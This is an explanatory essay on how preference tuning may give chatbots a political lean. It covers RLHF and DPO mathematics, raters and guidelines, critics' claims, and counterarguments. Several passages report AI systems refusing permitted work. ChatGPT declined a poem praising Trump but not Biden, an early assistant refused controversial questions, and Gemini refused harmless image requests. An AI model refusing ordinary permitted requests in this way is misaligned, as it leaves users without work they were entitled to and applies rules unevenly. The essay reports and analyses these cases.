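# Political Bias in Preference Tuning and the Ideological, Religious and Neutral Alternatives

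## How preference tuning works and where values enter it

Preference tuning is a stage in building a chatbot. A language model, which writes text by predicting one fragment after another, learns from judgements about which of several answers to the same request is better. These judgements come from paid raters, other AI models, or both. They range from how clear a recipe is to how well an answer handles abortion, immigration or religion, subjects on which people disagree about what makes an answer better.

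Preference tuning is the subject of a political dispute. Critics argue that the raters, or the companies that write their instructions, have given chatbots a left-leaning ideology. Others attribute the lean to the text that models learn from before raters are involved, or to the way researchers test for it, and some do not consider it a fault. Developers and governments have proposed replacing these chatbots with models that have a declared ideology, follow a religion or are meant to be neutral. How plausible any of these positions is depends a good deal on how judgements get into a model.

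### From raw text to a chatbot

Developers first train a network to predict what comes next in a very large collection of text, much of it from the internet. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text in whatever voice the opening words suggest and has no settled habit of answering questions. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave opening phrases to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The model continued "Medicare for All would" by predicting disaster for the American people, and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege".

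Everything after pretraining is called post-training. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT that OpenAI built from its GPT-3 base model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and later systems have mostly used variations of it. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers that contractors wrote, using about 13,000 prompts (the text a user sends). They then had their models produce four to nine answers to a prompt, and a rater ranked the answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

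OpenAI used these pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score and is meant to score the preferred answer in each pair above the other. In the last step, the chatbot answered about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the chatbot to raise its scores. No human judged those answers, so the raters influenced them only through the reward model's predictions of what a rater would have preferred. The full sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

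Post-training took far less computation than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report 3,640 petaflop/s-days for pretraining GPT-3, compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning. Yet raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The judgements of a few dozen people can greatly change how a model behaves, which is one reason the political argument has focused on post-training.

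### How a majority among raters becomes a habit of the model

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, an older statistical device for turning paired comparisons into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r_winner − r_loser). If 60% of raters prefer answer A, the best-fitting gap, r_A − r_B, is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405.

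In practice, most of the InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, to save money, so the reward model's training data rarely included split votes on the same pair. The model could learn of a 60/40 division only from different raters' conflicting choices on similar pairs, and in such data a real disagreement about values is hard to tell from carelessness.

The final optimisation does more than chase the highest score. A reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data, and a chatbot pushed hard enough will drift into odd answers that happen to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty is a coefficient, β, multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Looser accounts call the reference the base model, but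 it is normally the version that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the known solution to this trade-off:

tuned(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In this formula, x is the request, y is an answer, and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The tuned model is the reference model reweighted by the scores. The smaller β is, the further the scores can move the tuned model from the reference model.

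Suppose a request has two possible answers, A and B, the reference model gives each half the time, and 60% of raters prefer A. With β = 1, the reweighting favours A by exp(0.405), or 1.5 to 1, so the tuned model gives A 60% of the time, matching the raters' share. With β = 0.1, it favours A by exp(4.05), or nearly 58 to 1, so the model gives A about 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves that, in general, the optimum raises the raters' share to the power 1/β, and reports that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. InstructGPT used 0.02.

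The result also depends on where the reference model starts. The table applies the formula to the same 60/40 split among raters, with different reference models.

| Reference model gives A | Tuned model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 10% | 14% | 86% | over 99.9999% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% | over 99.9999% |

With a heavy penalty, a model that starts with a strong lean towards B keeps it, even though most raters reject B. With a light penalty, the model adopts the raters' majority view from any of these starting points, and the minority view almost disappears. The same procedure can therefore preserve a lean that came from the training text or replace it with the raters' own, depending on the size of the penalty, which companies rarely discuss in public.

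Researchers call the loss of minority views preference collapse, but they attribute it to different causes. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) traces it to a very lopsided reference model and demonstrates it in experiments on two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, uses the term for what happens with no penalty, when the optimal model gives the top-scoring answer every time. These accounts all describe a theoretical end point. Real training runs stop short of it, and real answers are whole texts with many alternatives, so the 98% is better read as the direction in which training pushes a model than as a forecast for any given chatbot.

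Amplification is sometimes welcome. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people hold a common misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it half the time. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that amplification can also reduce noise. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and much of that disagreement was probably random error, which a majority rule helps remove. To limit unwanted amplification, Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty in two, with one control for closeness to the reference model and another for variety. At one setting of the variety control, and leaving aside the pull of the reference model, answers appear in proportion to the raters' preferences. But quality fell when they increased variety that far, and the method worked best somewhere between proportional representation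 and ordinary tuning.

Preference tuning poses a problem for politics because the mathematics treats a 60/40 split among raters over the minimum wage the same way as a 60/40 split over a chemistry fact. The majority preference it amplifies can also be nonpartisan. If most raters prefer answers that set out both sides, the tuned model will almost always set out both sides.

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from the formula for the tuned model and solves it for the score:

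r(x, y) = β log[tuned(y | x) / reference(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a quantity that developers can minimise directly on the pairs of winners and losers. Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, most strongly where the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. DPO has the same objective as RLHF, and majority preferences affect the result in the same way. Meta relied on DPO in post-training Llama 3.1 and, as Tam notes, used no reinforcement learning at any stage. A complaint about "RLHF" is therefore often about the preference data, whichever algorithm is trained on it.

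### The points at which someone chooses

Values can enter at eight points: the pretraining text, the example answers, the choice of prompts, the rater guidelines, the choice of raters, the handling of their disagreements, any written principles that an AI judge applies, and the system prompt.

Pretraining text limits which answers later stages can select. Preference tuning multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an answer that model gives zero probability stays at zero however well it would score. Training on the example answers then shifts the model's probabilities. The resulting model is both the starting point for preference tuning and the reference model that the penalty keeps the tuned model close to.

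The choice of prompts determines which subjects raters judge. OpenAI took most of the prompts for its InstructGPT comparisons from customers of an early test service, whose waiting list it had started with its own employees. Contractors labelled 7.7% of the prompts used to train the reward model as asking for opinionated content and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgement. With so few direct examples, the model probably learned much of its behaviour on political questions by generalising from what raters liked in answers on other subjects.

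A company influences preference tuning most directly through its guidelines for raters. OpenAI told its raters to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers. It prioritized helpfulness while collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Some of the guidance concerned facts. For example, if a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good answer had to reject the premise. Other parts required value judgments. A harmless answer had to avoid "biased language against a particular group", and raters had to decide what counted as biased.

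How developers should choose raters and handle disagreement among them depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that developers tend to conflate. Raters may extend the designers' judgment by rating as the designers would, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or act as a representative sample of the public with some authority of their own to decide. A company that wants raters to extend its designers' judgment should screen them for agreement with its staff and treat dissent as noise. If the raters are meant to represent the public, the company should instead select them at random and not remove anyone for disagreeing. Whether to follow the majority or give minorities extra weight is then a question of fairness.

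Coyne places InstructGPT under extension, and its developers openly wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". An early Anthropic project instead let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne reads as a search for evidence. On the extension model, a politically skewed pool of raters is not a fault if the designers share the same skew. Coyne warns that a company can present its raters as independent experts or as the voice of the public while keeping the real decisions to itself, so that it appears to have handed over responsibility for the results when it has not.

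Written principles can replace most of the human raters. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgements of harmfulness with those of a language model. The model first answered provocative requests, criticised each answer against a principle drawn at random from a short list, and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. That model then produced pairs of answers, and an AI judge picked the better one in each pair according to a principle. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness. They made the change partly because raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions.

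About ten principles replaced the tens of thousands of human labels normally needed. This makes the process more open, because a reader can inspect ten sentences but cannot usefully inspect that many rankings. The developer still makes a value choice in picking the principles. Bai and colleagues say that they picked theirs in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes, and that a developer cannot avoid choosing some principles, even if they stay hidden. Coyne adds that the judge model has to apply words like "harmful" to particular cases, and that its interpretation of those words comes from its pretraining text. A bias in that text can therefore re-enter through the model's judgments.

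After training, the company or a business building on its model can add a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's conversation. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, lists balanced perspectives on controversial topics as a default that businesses building on the model may switch off, for instance to provide one-sided material for debate practice. Two products built on the same model can therefore differ politically without retraining.

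### Who the raters were, and what has taken over from them

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. It chose them partly by how often they agreed with its researchers when ranking answers and flagging sensitive text, including political material, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. Even after this screening, pairs of contractors agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, about three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The published results also cover gender and ethnicity but not political views, so even the best-known group of raters in the field provides no direct evidence of how raters vote.

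Raters at other companies and in other years may have been quite different. For an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports on 21 raters who were more likely to be White and American. Disclosures became sparser after InstructGPT. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers publish about their methods, found no further information on raters for GPT-4 or later work. Researchers have had to use their own raters to test how a model changes when different people do the rating.

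Collecting preference data has since become an industry. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, developers buy comparisons from specialist vendors in weekly batches, under detailed instructions that both sides agree beforehand, and a smaller contract costs about $500,000. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Some companies also collect judgements from ordinary users, by showing them two answers side by side or a thumbs-up button, though they do not always train on these judgements.

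AI feedback has replaced some human feedback. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, and that many newcomers leave out human data because of the cost. The other main use of human workers is now in writing prompts and in tasks at the edge of what models can do. Anthropic disclosed in January 2026 that Claude uses the company's constitution to produce training material for future versions of Claude, including rankings of possible responses. In this case, the rater, the guidelines and the chatbot all come from one company, and the outside contractors whom critics have in mind have no part in the ranking.

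The other large change is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether code passes its tests or whether a final answer matches the known solution, and no one's preference affects the score. Tam credits this method with producing the current generation of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It has mostly been added to preference tuning rather than replacing it. Tülu 3, an open model, was trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then verifiable rewards. The method works only when a program can check the answer, and no program can verify whether a reply about abortion was fair. On contested subjects, the training signal therefore still comes from a rater's judgement or from an AI judge applying principles that somebody wrote.

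## The case that raters and companies impose an ideology

Critics on the political right point out that preference tuning involves only a small number of raters and company staff. They argue that most of these people are left of centre, that the finished chatbots lean the same way, and that companies still present the answers as neutral. Some also warn that training a model to give approved answers instead of true ones teaches it to deceive.

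### Who has made the claim, and when

OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk posted on 16 December 2022, 16 days after the company released ChatGPT, that training AI to be woke, "in other words, lie", was deadly (Fortune, 2023). Users soon supplied examples. In February 2023 ChatGPT declined to write a poem praising Donald Trump, saying it gave only neutral and informative answers, but raised no such objection for Joe Biden (Fortune, 2023). In a television interview on 17 April 2023, Musk said that ChatGPT was "being trained to be politically correct" and that he wanted to build a competitor called TruthGPT (The Washington Times, 2023).

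Musk has since softened towards one competitor without withdrawing the claim. In February 2026 he wrote that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization". On 6 May, the day his company SpaceX announced that it would lease a supercomputer to Anthropic, he said that nobody he had met there had set off his "evil detector", according to the Star-Telegram. Analysts interviewed for *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) attributed the deal to SpaceX's coming share sale. Musk praised the staff's character and competence but did not mention how they train their models. He has also given a different cause for the bias. In a later warning, summarised in AM 1380 The Answer's *Musk issues woke AI warning*, he said it was hard to remove because the internet holds so much woke content. On that account, at least part of the bias comes from pretraining text rather than from raters or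 guideline writers.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has made stronger claims over time. In a June 2023 essay, reported by Fortune (2023), he compared the dispute over AI guardrails to earlier fights over social media moderation. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss that the slant was "100% intentional". UnHerd (2024) quotes him as saying that large groups of employees "determine these policies and write them down and encode them into these systems", and that most people at AI companies agree with the politics involved. His firm, a16z, published a summary of a later conversation with Joe Rogan that still lists censorship among the concerns.

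David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, put more of the blame on governments. In an October 2025 post quoted by 404 Media, he accused Anthropic of an agenda to "backdoor Woke AI" through states such as California. While still in office, he also attacked a Colorado law that makes developers liable if a model's effects fall unequally on protected groups. Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'* reports his argument that such rules force developers to add a "DEI layer" (for diversity, equity and inclusion). In May 2026, after leaving the post, he said on a podcast that he agreed with Musk about the danger of teaching AI to lie. Benzinga's *David Sacks Backs Elon Musk On AI Bias, Warns Systems Could 'Lie'* reports that he again blamed government, this time President Biden's executive order on AI. Biden signed that order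 in October 2023 and Colorado passed its law in 2024, both too late to explain the early complaints, so the two measures could at most have reinforced an existing lean. The Trump administration made the complaint federal policy in 2025 with an order against "woke AI" in government purchasing.

The researcher David Rozado has been more careful about causes than any of these men. His March 2023 brief for the conservative Manhattan Institute, *Danger in the Machine*, reported that 14 of 15 political questionnaires placed ChatGPT left of centre. He listed several possible sources of the bias: text from left-leaning institutions, the raters' own biases, slanted instructions to raters, and decisions by the designers, deliberate or not. In a *Q+A* with Campus Reform, he added that nobody outside OpenAI could know which of them was responsible.

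By January 2025, Rozado had tested 20 conversational models in four ways and still found a left lean in most of them. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) is more tentative about the lean's origin than the earlier brief. Base models also leaned slightly left, so post-training may have unintentionally amplified an existing lean. Rozado also allows that post-training might be entirely neutral, since base models often write incoherently, which could hide a lean that was already there.

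The most useful remark for the critics came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a podcast interview in March 2023, days after GPT-4's release. "The bias I'm most nervous about is the bias of the human feedback raters," he said, as quoted in New Atlas' *Mightier than the sword*. OpenAI was still working out how to select raters and check that they were a representative sample. Altman also said the company tried to avoid San Francisco groupthink and did so better than its neighbours, but was probably "still pretty deeply in it". He was describing a risk, and he offered no evidence that raters had caused the lean people complained about.

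OpenAI has since estimated, from a sample of real traffic, that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. That figure covers all responses, and most of them aren't about politics, so it could be tiny even if answers to political questions were often biased. The estimate also doesn't address Altman's worry about who the raters are.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

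These statements combine three accounts of how an ideology gets into a model. In the rater version, raters' political opinions affect which answers they prefer, perhaps without their noticing. In the guideline version, the instructions favor one outlook, so conservative and progressive raters who follow them produce the same data. In the design version, company staff shape the outcome through everything they control, from the example answers to the system prompt. Altman was worried about the rater version, while Andreessen was describing the design version and insisting that it is deliberate. Staff who mostly agree with each other could also do this unintentionally, because they may not notice a political assumption they all share.

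The three accounts predict different results if a developer changes one part of the process and leaves the rest alone.

| If the lean comes from | New raters, same guidelines | New guidelines, same raters | An AI judge applying the same guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raters' own politics | Lean changes | Lean mostly stays | Raters' contribution disappears |
| Slanted guidelines | Lean stays | Lean changes | Lean stays |
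| Staff choices throughout the design | Lean mostly stays | Lean changes in part | Lean mostly stays |

They also differ on where the lean should be strongest. Raters' personal politics should matter most on subjects the guidelines leave open, while slanted guidelines should matter most on the subjects they address, which at OpenAI included harm and biased language about groups. The answers Rozado collected in January 2023 don't fit either pattern neatly. ChatGPT favoured gay marriage and said that white people benefit from privilege, but it also favoured a minimum wage, higher taxes on the wealthy and more regulation of corporations, which a rule against biased language doesn't cover. Either the model generalised from one kind of progressive answer to another, or the economic views had some other source.

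A second, less well known and perhaps more telling experiment in Rozado's 2023 brief tested OpenAI's moderation system, a separate model that flags hateful text. Rozado used 356 negative adjectives and 19 templates to build thousands of sentences, then compared those that differed only in the group they named. The system flagged insults to women more often than identical insults to men, and insults to liberals and Democrats more often than identical insults to conservatives and Republicans.

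A policy of protecting disadvantaged groups might explain why the system protected women more than men, but not why it protected Democrats more than Republicans, or why it was not particularly protective of old people and the poor. That pattern looks more like the result of the labellers' sympathies, or of a slant in the text the model learned from, than of a written rule. But OpenAI's labelling instructions for the system would be better evidence of the cause than its outputs are, and the system is a moderation filter, so the chatbot may not share its biases.

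The design version is the hardest to test because it fits almost any result. If new raters make no difference, its supporters can point to the guidelines, and if new guidelines make no difference, they can point to the example answers. The same results would fit a lean that comes from pretraining text. A better test is to compare companies whose leaders have different politics. In Rozado's 2025 ranking, an early version of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, had the second-smallest lean of the 20 conversational models, but it still leaned moderately left. Musk had campaigned against woke AI since 2022, so if leadership determined the outcome, Grok should have leaned less to the left. The result suggests that leaders have some influence and that something else pushes models left at every company, though one model is weak evidence.

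Staff can quickly change a model's politics, at least through the system prompt. xAI once blamed a series of politically charged answers from Grok on an employee who had added unauthorised instructions to the system prompt, a change that involved no raters.

### The Gemini images

The episode that most helped the critics' case involved images made by Google's Gemini chatbot. At the beginning of February 2024, Google let Gemini generate images of people, using a model called Imagen 2. Within weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complaining that Gemini apparently refused to depict white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google suspended the feature on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

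Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning did not allow for requests where a range was plainly inappropriate, such as those with a particular historical setting. Separately, the model became far more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan said that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should have produced exactly that, and that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse images of any group.

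Andreessen cites Gemini's Black George Washington as proof of intent. Raghavan's account partly supports him, since Google did decide that Gemini should show people of many ethnicities when a prompt didn't specify one. Staff made that value choice for everyone who used the product. But nothing in the account suggests that anyone wanted a false picture of the eighteenth century, and a company competently pursuing an ideology would be unlikely to choose results that forced it to withdraw the feature within a month. The episode is good evidence that staff can build a social preference into a product and fail to test it on obvious cases.

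The Gemini episode is much weaker evidence about raters. Raghavan does not mention them or explain what the tuning consisted of, so it may not have involved preference judgements. The fault was also in an image feature, and a chatbot's answers about abortion or taxes could lean for quite different reasons. The Gemini error was so damaging because it was easy to see. Anyone can tell that a picture of a Viking looks wrong, but a reader may need to compare many answers on immigration to notice that one side's arguments are consistently better put.

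### What the laboratories have disclosed

Little public information exists about raters and their guidelines, and much of it comes from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. In February 2023, as complaints about ChatGPT grew, OpenAI promised to reduce "both glaring and subtle" bias and to let users customise the chatbot's behaviour, as Bass (2023) reported in *Buzzy ChatGPT chatbot is so error-prone*. The company also released an excerpt from its guidelines telling reviewers not to favour any political group.

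That instruction is evidence against the simplest version of the claim about guidelines, that a company orders its raters to reward progressive answers. But it comes from an excerpt, and the full document could still favour one side less directly. Even a rule that sounds neutral can do so, depending on which statements somebody decides are harmful or which groups need protection. Worked examples probably matter more than the general rule, since they show raters what the company wants. A company can certainly write a political preference into its guidelines, as xAI did when it told its raters to watch for "woke ideology".

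Outsiders can read the principles behind Claude's rankings in Anthropic's published constitution, but they cannot see how the model applies them in each comparison. For human raters, outsiders lack the complete guidelines, the changes made to them over time and the raters' political views, all of which they would need to tell the three versions apart. Critics can fairly complain about this secrecy, but it does not show which way the hidden material leans.

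Defenders of the companies reply that raters are mostly contract workers who apply someone else's rules and have little room to express their own opinions. The InstructGPT contractors partly support this reply, since few of those surveyed were American and they were unlikely to bring San Francisco politics to their ratings. But instructions never cover everything, and some of the disagreement that remained among those contractors after screening may have reflected their values.

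The reply is less successful as a defence of the companies. The more faithfully raters follow instructions, the more the result depends on whoever wrote them, so the reply weakens the rater version but supports the guideline version. It also helps the design version, because a company that screens raters for agreement with its researchers, as OpenAI did, can recruit people who share its outlook without asking how they vote. If the company later replaced its raters and screened the new ones in the same way, the model's lean might well stay the same even if raters' values had been shaping it. A fair test of the rater version therefore needs raters who haven't been screened for agreement with the staff.

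Rozado's 2025 report also raises the possibility that annotators may choose the answers they think their employer expects, regardless of their own opinions or what the guidelines require. A conservative contractor who assumes that a Californian technology company wants progressive answers would then choose them without being told to. Hiring new raters would not fix this if they made the same assumption. Forbidding political favouritism in the guidelines would not fix it either, unless the raters believed the company meant it.

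## The case that the lean has other causes or is not a fault

A chatbot could lean left without any rater or employee preferring left-wing answers. Some developers and researchers blame the lean on the balance of published text. Thilo Hagendorff, who studies AI ethics at the University of Stuttgart, argues that any model trained to be harmless and honest will lean left. Others say an accurate model will look partisan whenever one side is wrong more often. These explanations can overlap, but the people who hold them disagree about whether the lean needs fixing. Meta treats it as a defect and is trying to remove it, while Hagendorff thinks removing it would make models worse.

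### The balance of published text

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that leading language models had historically leaned left on debated topics because of "the types of training data available on the internet". Experts gave a similar explanation in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), and Musk has also blamed the internet at times. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) suggests that models differ so little because they all draw on a "politically-tilted informational well".

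For pretraining text to explain the lean, the text has to lean left, the base model has to pick up the lean, and post-training has to leave it in place. A clear majority among raters would usually override the base model's lean. But so few InstructGPT prompts asked for opinions that on many political subjects there may have been no clear majority to learn from, and the lean could have survived.

The claim that the training text leans left needs more care, because a base model's lean is an average over many political voices, like those Tam drew from Llama, whereas a chatbot mostly uses one. If post-training teaches a model to write like well-educated professionals, the model may also pick up the politics common in their writing, even if no rater judged a political answer. The text and post-training would then both be causes of the lean.

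The similarity between models is weak evidence for either explanation, because companies share training methods and aims as well as text from the internet. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) challenges the explanation that the lean comes from training text. It argues that geopolitical bias, such as a tendency to find one country's military action justified, enters in post-training, and that the language of the prompt can amplify it. Bias on domestic left-right issues may arise differently.

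If the lean comes from the training text, the companies are still more responsible for it than the raters are. They filter the text they collect, and their decisions about which sources are good enough to train on can shift its political balance.

### The argument that the lean is inevitable

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, gives the most ambitious defence of the lean. The argument has five premises:

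1. Developers align models by training them to be helpful, harmless and honest, and these aims involve value choices.
2. In practice, harmlessness means discouraging hate speech, harassment, misinformation and exclusion, which reflects progressive ideas about inclusion and discrimination.
3. Honesty means following the best evidence or expert consensus, which people on the far right reject more often on subjects such as climate change and vaccines.
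4. Developers' alignment documents leave out values that matter more to conservatives, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity.
5. Base models do not necessarily lean left, so the lean comes from training towards these aims.

Hagendorff concludes that harmless and honest systems "must necessarily exhibit left-wing political bias", and that researchers who call this a problem are in effect arguing against alignment. The fifth premise of the argument conflicts with Meta's explanation that the lean comes from training data. Hagendorff quotes Meta's statement about the lean but leaves out the sentence giving that explanation.

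Helpfulness adds almost no support to the argument, and it may even count against the conclusion. A helpful model would write a conservative user's speech on gun rights just as well as it writes a progressive's speech on gun control.

Hagendorff also cites research linking left-led governments to lower inequality, less military spending and, in the United States, longer lives. These are correlations, and the choice of outcomes favours the left. Someone who wanted to reduce harm might also ask about crime, economic growth or the number of abortions. Whether lower military spending prevents harm depends on whether armies deter attacks. The article cites findings that liberals score higher on openness and reflective thinking, but these are averages across people and cannot show that a particular left-wing policy does less harm.

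### Whether harm avoidance is left-wing

Hagendorff's fourth premise draws on moral foundations theory, which holds that people judge right and wrong through several distinct concerns, usually listed as harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In surveys, liberals put more weight on harm and fairness than conservatives do. But *Moving Morality Beyond the In-Group* summarises this research as showing that conservatives care about the other three "in addition to Harm and Fairness". On this theory, avoiding harm is largely common ground, and a model leans left because its developers wrote down only some of the values that people hold, though they could have included more. Hagendorff describes what a "right-wing alignment" might emphasise, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that alignment must lean left.

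A rival theory creates a different problem for the argument. Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues argue in *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions* that everyone's moral judgements are about harm, and that liberals and conservatives disagree about who is especially vulnerable to it. They doubt that moral foundations are separate, partly because scores for loyalty and authority correlate at 0.88. They expected liberals to see more vulnerability in the environment and in groups such as undocumented immigrants and transgender people, and conservatives to see more in the police, other people in authority, and God. The published version, *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* by Womick, Kubin and colleagues, finds in twelve studies that these assumptions usually explain the link between ideology and moral judgement better than moral foundations do.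 The participants in the earlier version were all in the United States, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

Many conservative positions are easy to state as claims about harm. Opponents of abortion see the fetus as a victim, opponents of affirmative action say it harms qualified applicants who lose places because of their race, and supporters of strict border control emphasise the danger to citizens. More generally, Womick and colleagues find that liberals tend to see vulnerability as a matter of group membership, while conservatives tend to see it as individual and more evenly spread. A rule against harm can follow the liberal view by giving some groups extra protection from insults, or the conservative view by treating the same insult equally whoever it targets.

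If this is right, "harmless" does not favour a side until somebody decides whose harm counts, and Hagendorff's second premise describes how companies have decided. This helps the critics because it is close to their claim that slanted guidelines cause the lean. Hagendorff could reply that the liberal reading is correct because some groups suffer more. That may be true, but it does not follow from the aim of being harmless and needs its own argument.

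### Whether "inevitable" is justified

The lean is inevitable only if every reasonable version of these aims would produce it in every country and period. Hagendorff's evidence comes mostly from recent Western politics, much of it American, and the side that rejects expert opinion can change. In 1948 the Soviet government endorsed Trofim Lysenko's rejection of genetics, so an honest chatbot then would have contradicted a communist state. In a country where the left opposed genetically modified crops, a model that followed scientific opinion on their safety would look right-wing on that issue.

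Even the present asymmetry between parties in sharing untrustworthy news varies between countries. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* reports that the share of Republican politicians' links that led to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9% in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022, while the Democratic share stayed below 1%. The pattern was different in the other countries studied.

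Hagendorff also relies on *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024), which found that reward models trained on factual datasets usually favoured left-leaning statements. Hagendorff thinks this is probably because accepting the scientific consensus on issues like climate matches the liberal position. However, Fulay and colleagues left the cause open, and their models leaned left more strongly on labour unions than on climate change.

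A more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. Hagendorff at one point calls the lean "a predictable outcome" of the standards developers have chosen. Given how American companies currently interpret harm and how American parties are now divided, the companies' aims probably push models left on discrimination and climate. Those aims do much less to explain why ChatGPT favoured higher taxes on the wealthy in Rozado's early tests.

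### Whether accuracy looks partisan

If one party's supporters make more false claims, a model that follows the evidence will correct them more often, and they may experience this as bias. This accuracy argument doesn't depend on any view of harm. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes the philosopher Dan Williams, who calls language models a "technocratising force" that moves influence back towards experts.

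The best evidence that Republicans share more misinformation than Democrats comes from Community Notes, the system on Musk's platform X in which users attach corrections to misleading posts. A note counts as helpful only if users who usually disagree with each other approve it, so the ratings don't depend on professional fact-checkers, who are often accused of leaning left. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) analysed 218,382 proposed notes on English-language posts. Of the 19,569 rated helpful, about 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. Republicans did not post more than Democrats overall. The gap was largest on health, where Republicans wrote 82% of the flagged posts, and smallest on the economy, where they wrote 64%.

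AI fact-checkers show the same asymmetry. *@Grok Is This True?* covers about 1.67 million requests in 2025 for Grok or a bot from the AI search company Perplexity to check posts on X. Both bots were more likely to rate Republican posts inaccurate. Grok's result is particularly useful because its maker has campaigned against left-wing bias.

But these studies are about posts, and the share of false posts from a party's supporters is weak evidence of whether its policies are right. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* (Clemm von Hohenberg, 2023) found that in a random sample of American political news, false items suited conservatives' views more than true items did, by about half a point on a scale from −2 to 2. Conservatives were also somewhat worse at telling true from false, while liberals were more inclined to believe news that suited them. Both differences tended to disappear when the researcher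 balanced the items politically. The asymmetry may therefore depend largely on which false stories are in circulation. If so, accuracy would explain less of a model's lean on a paired-prompt test, where the model gets matching requests from each side, than of its lean on a sample of viral claims.

Grok also shows that a model can accept mainstream science and still lean right of centre on policy. Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines* describes it as surprisingly consistent in giving scientifically accurate answers on climate change, vaccines and evolution. When the journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested popular chatbots on policy and social questions, he found that Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right on average, though all the chatbots moved people away from extreme positions and towards views closer to those of experts.

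### How many disputes turn on facts

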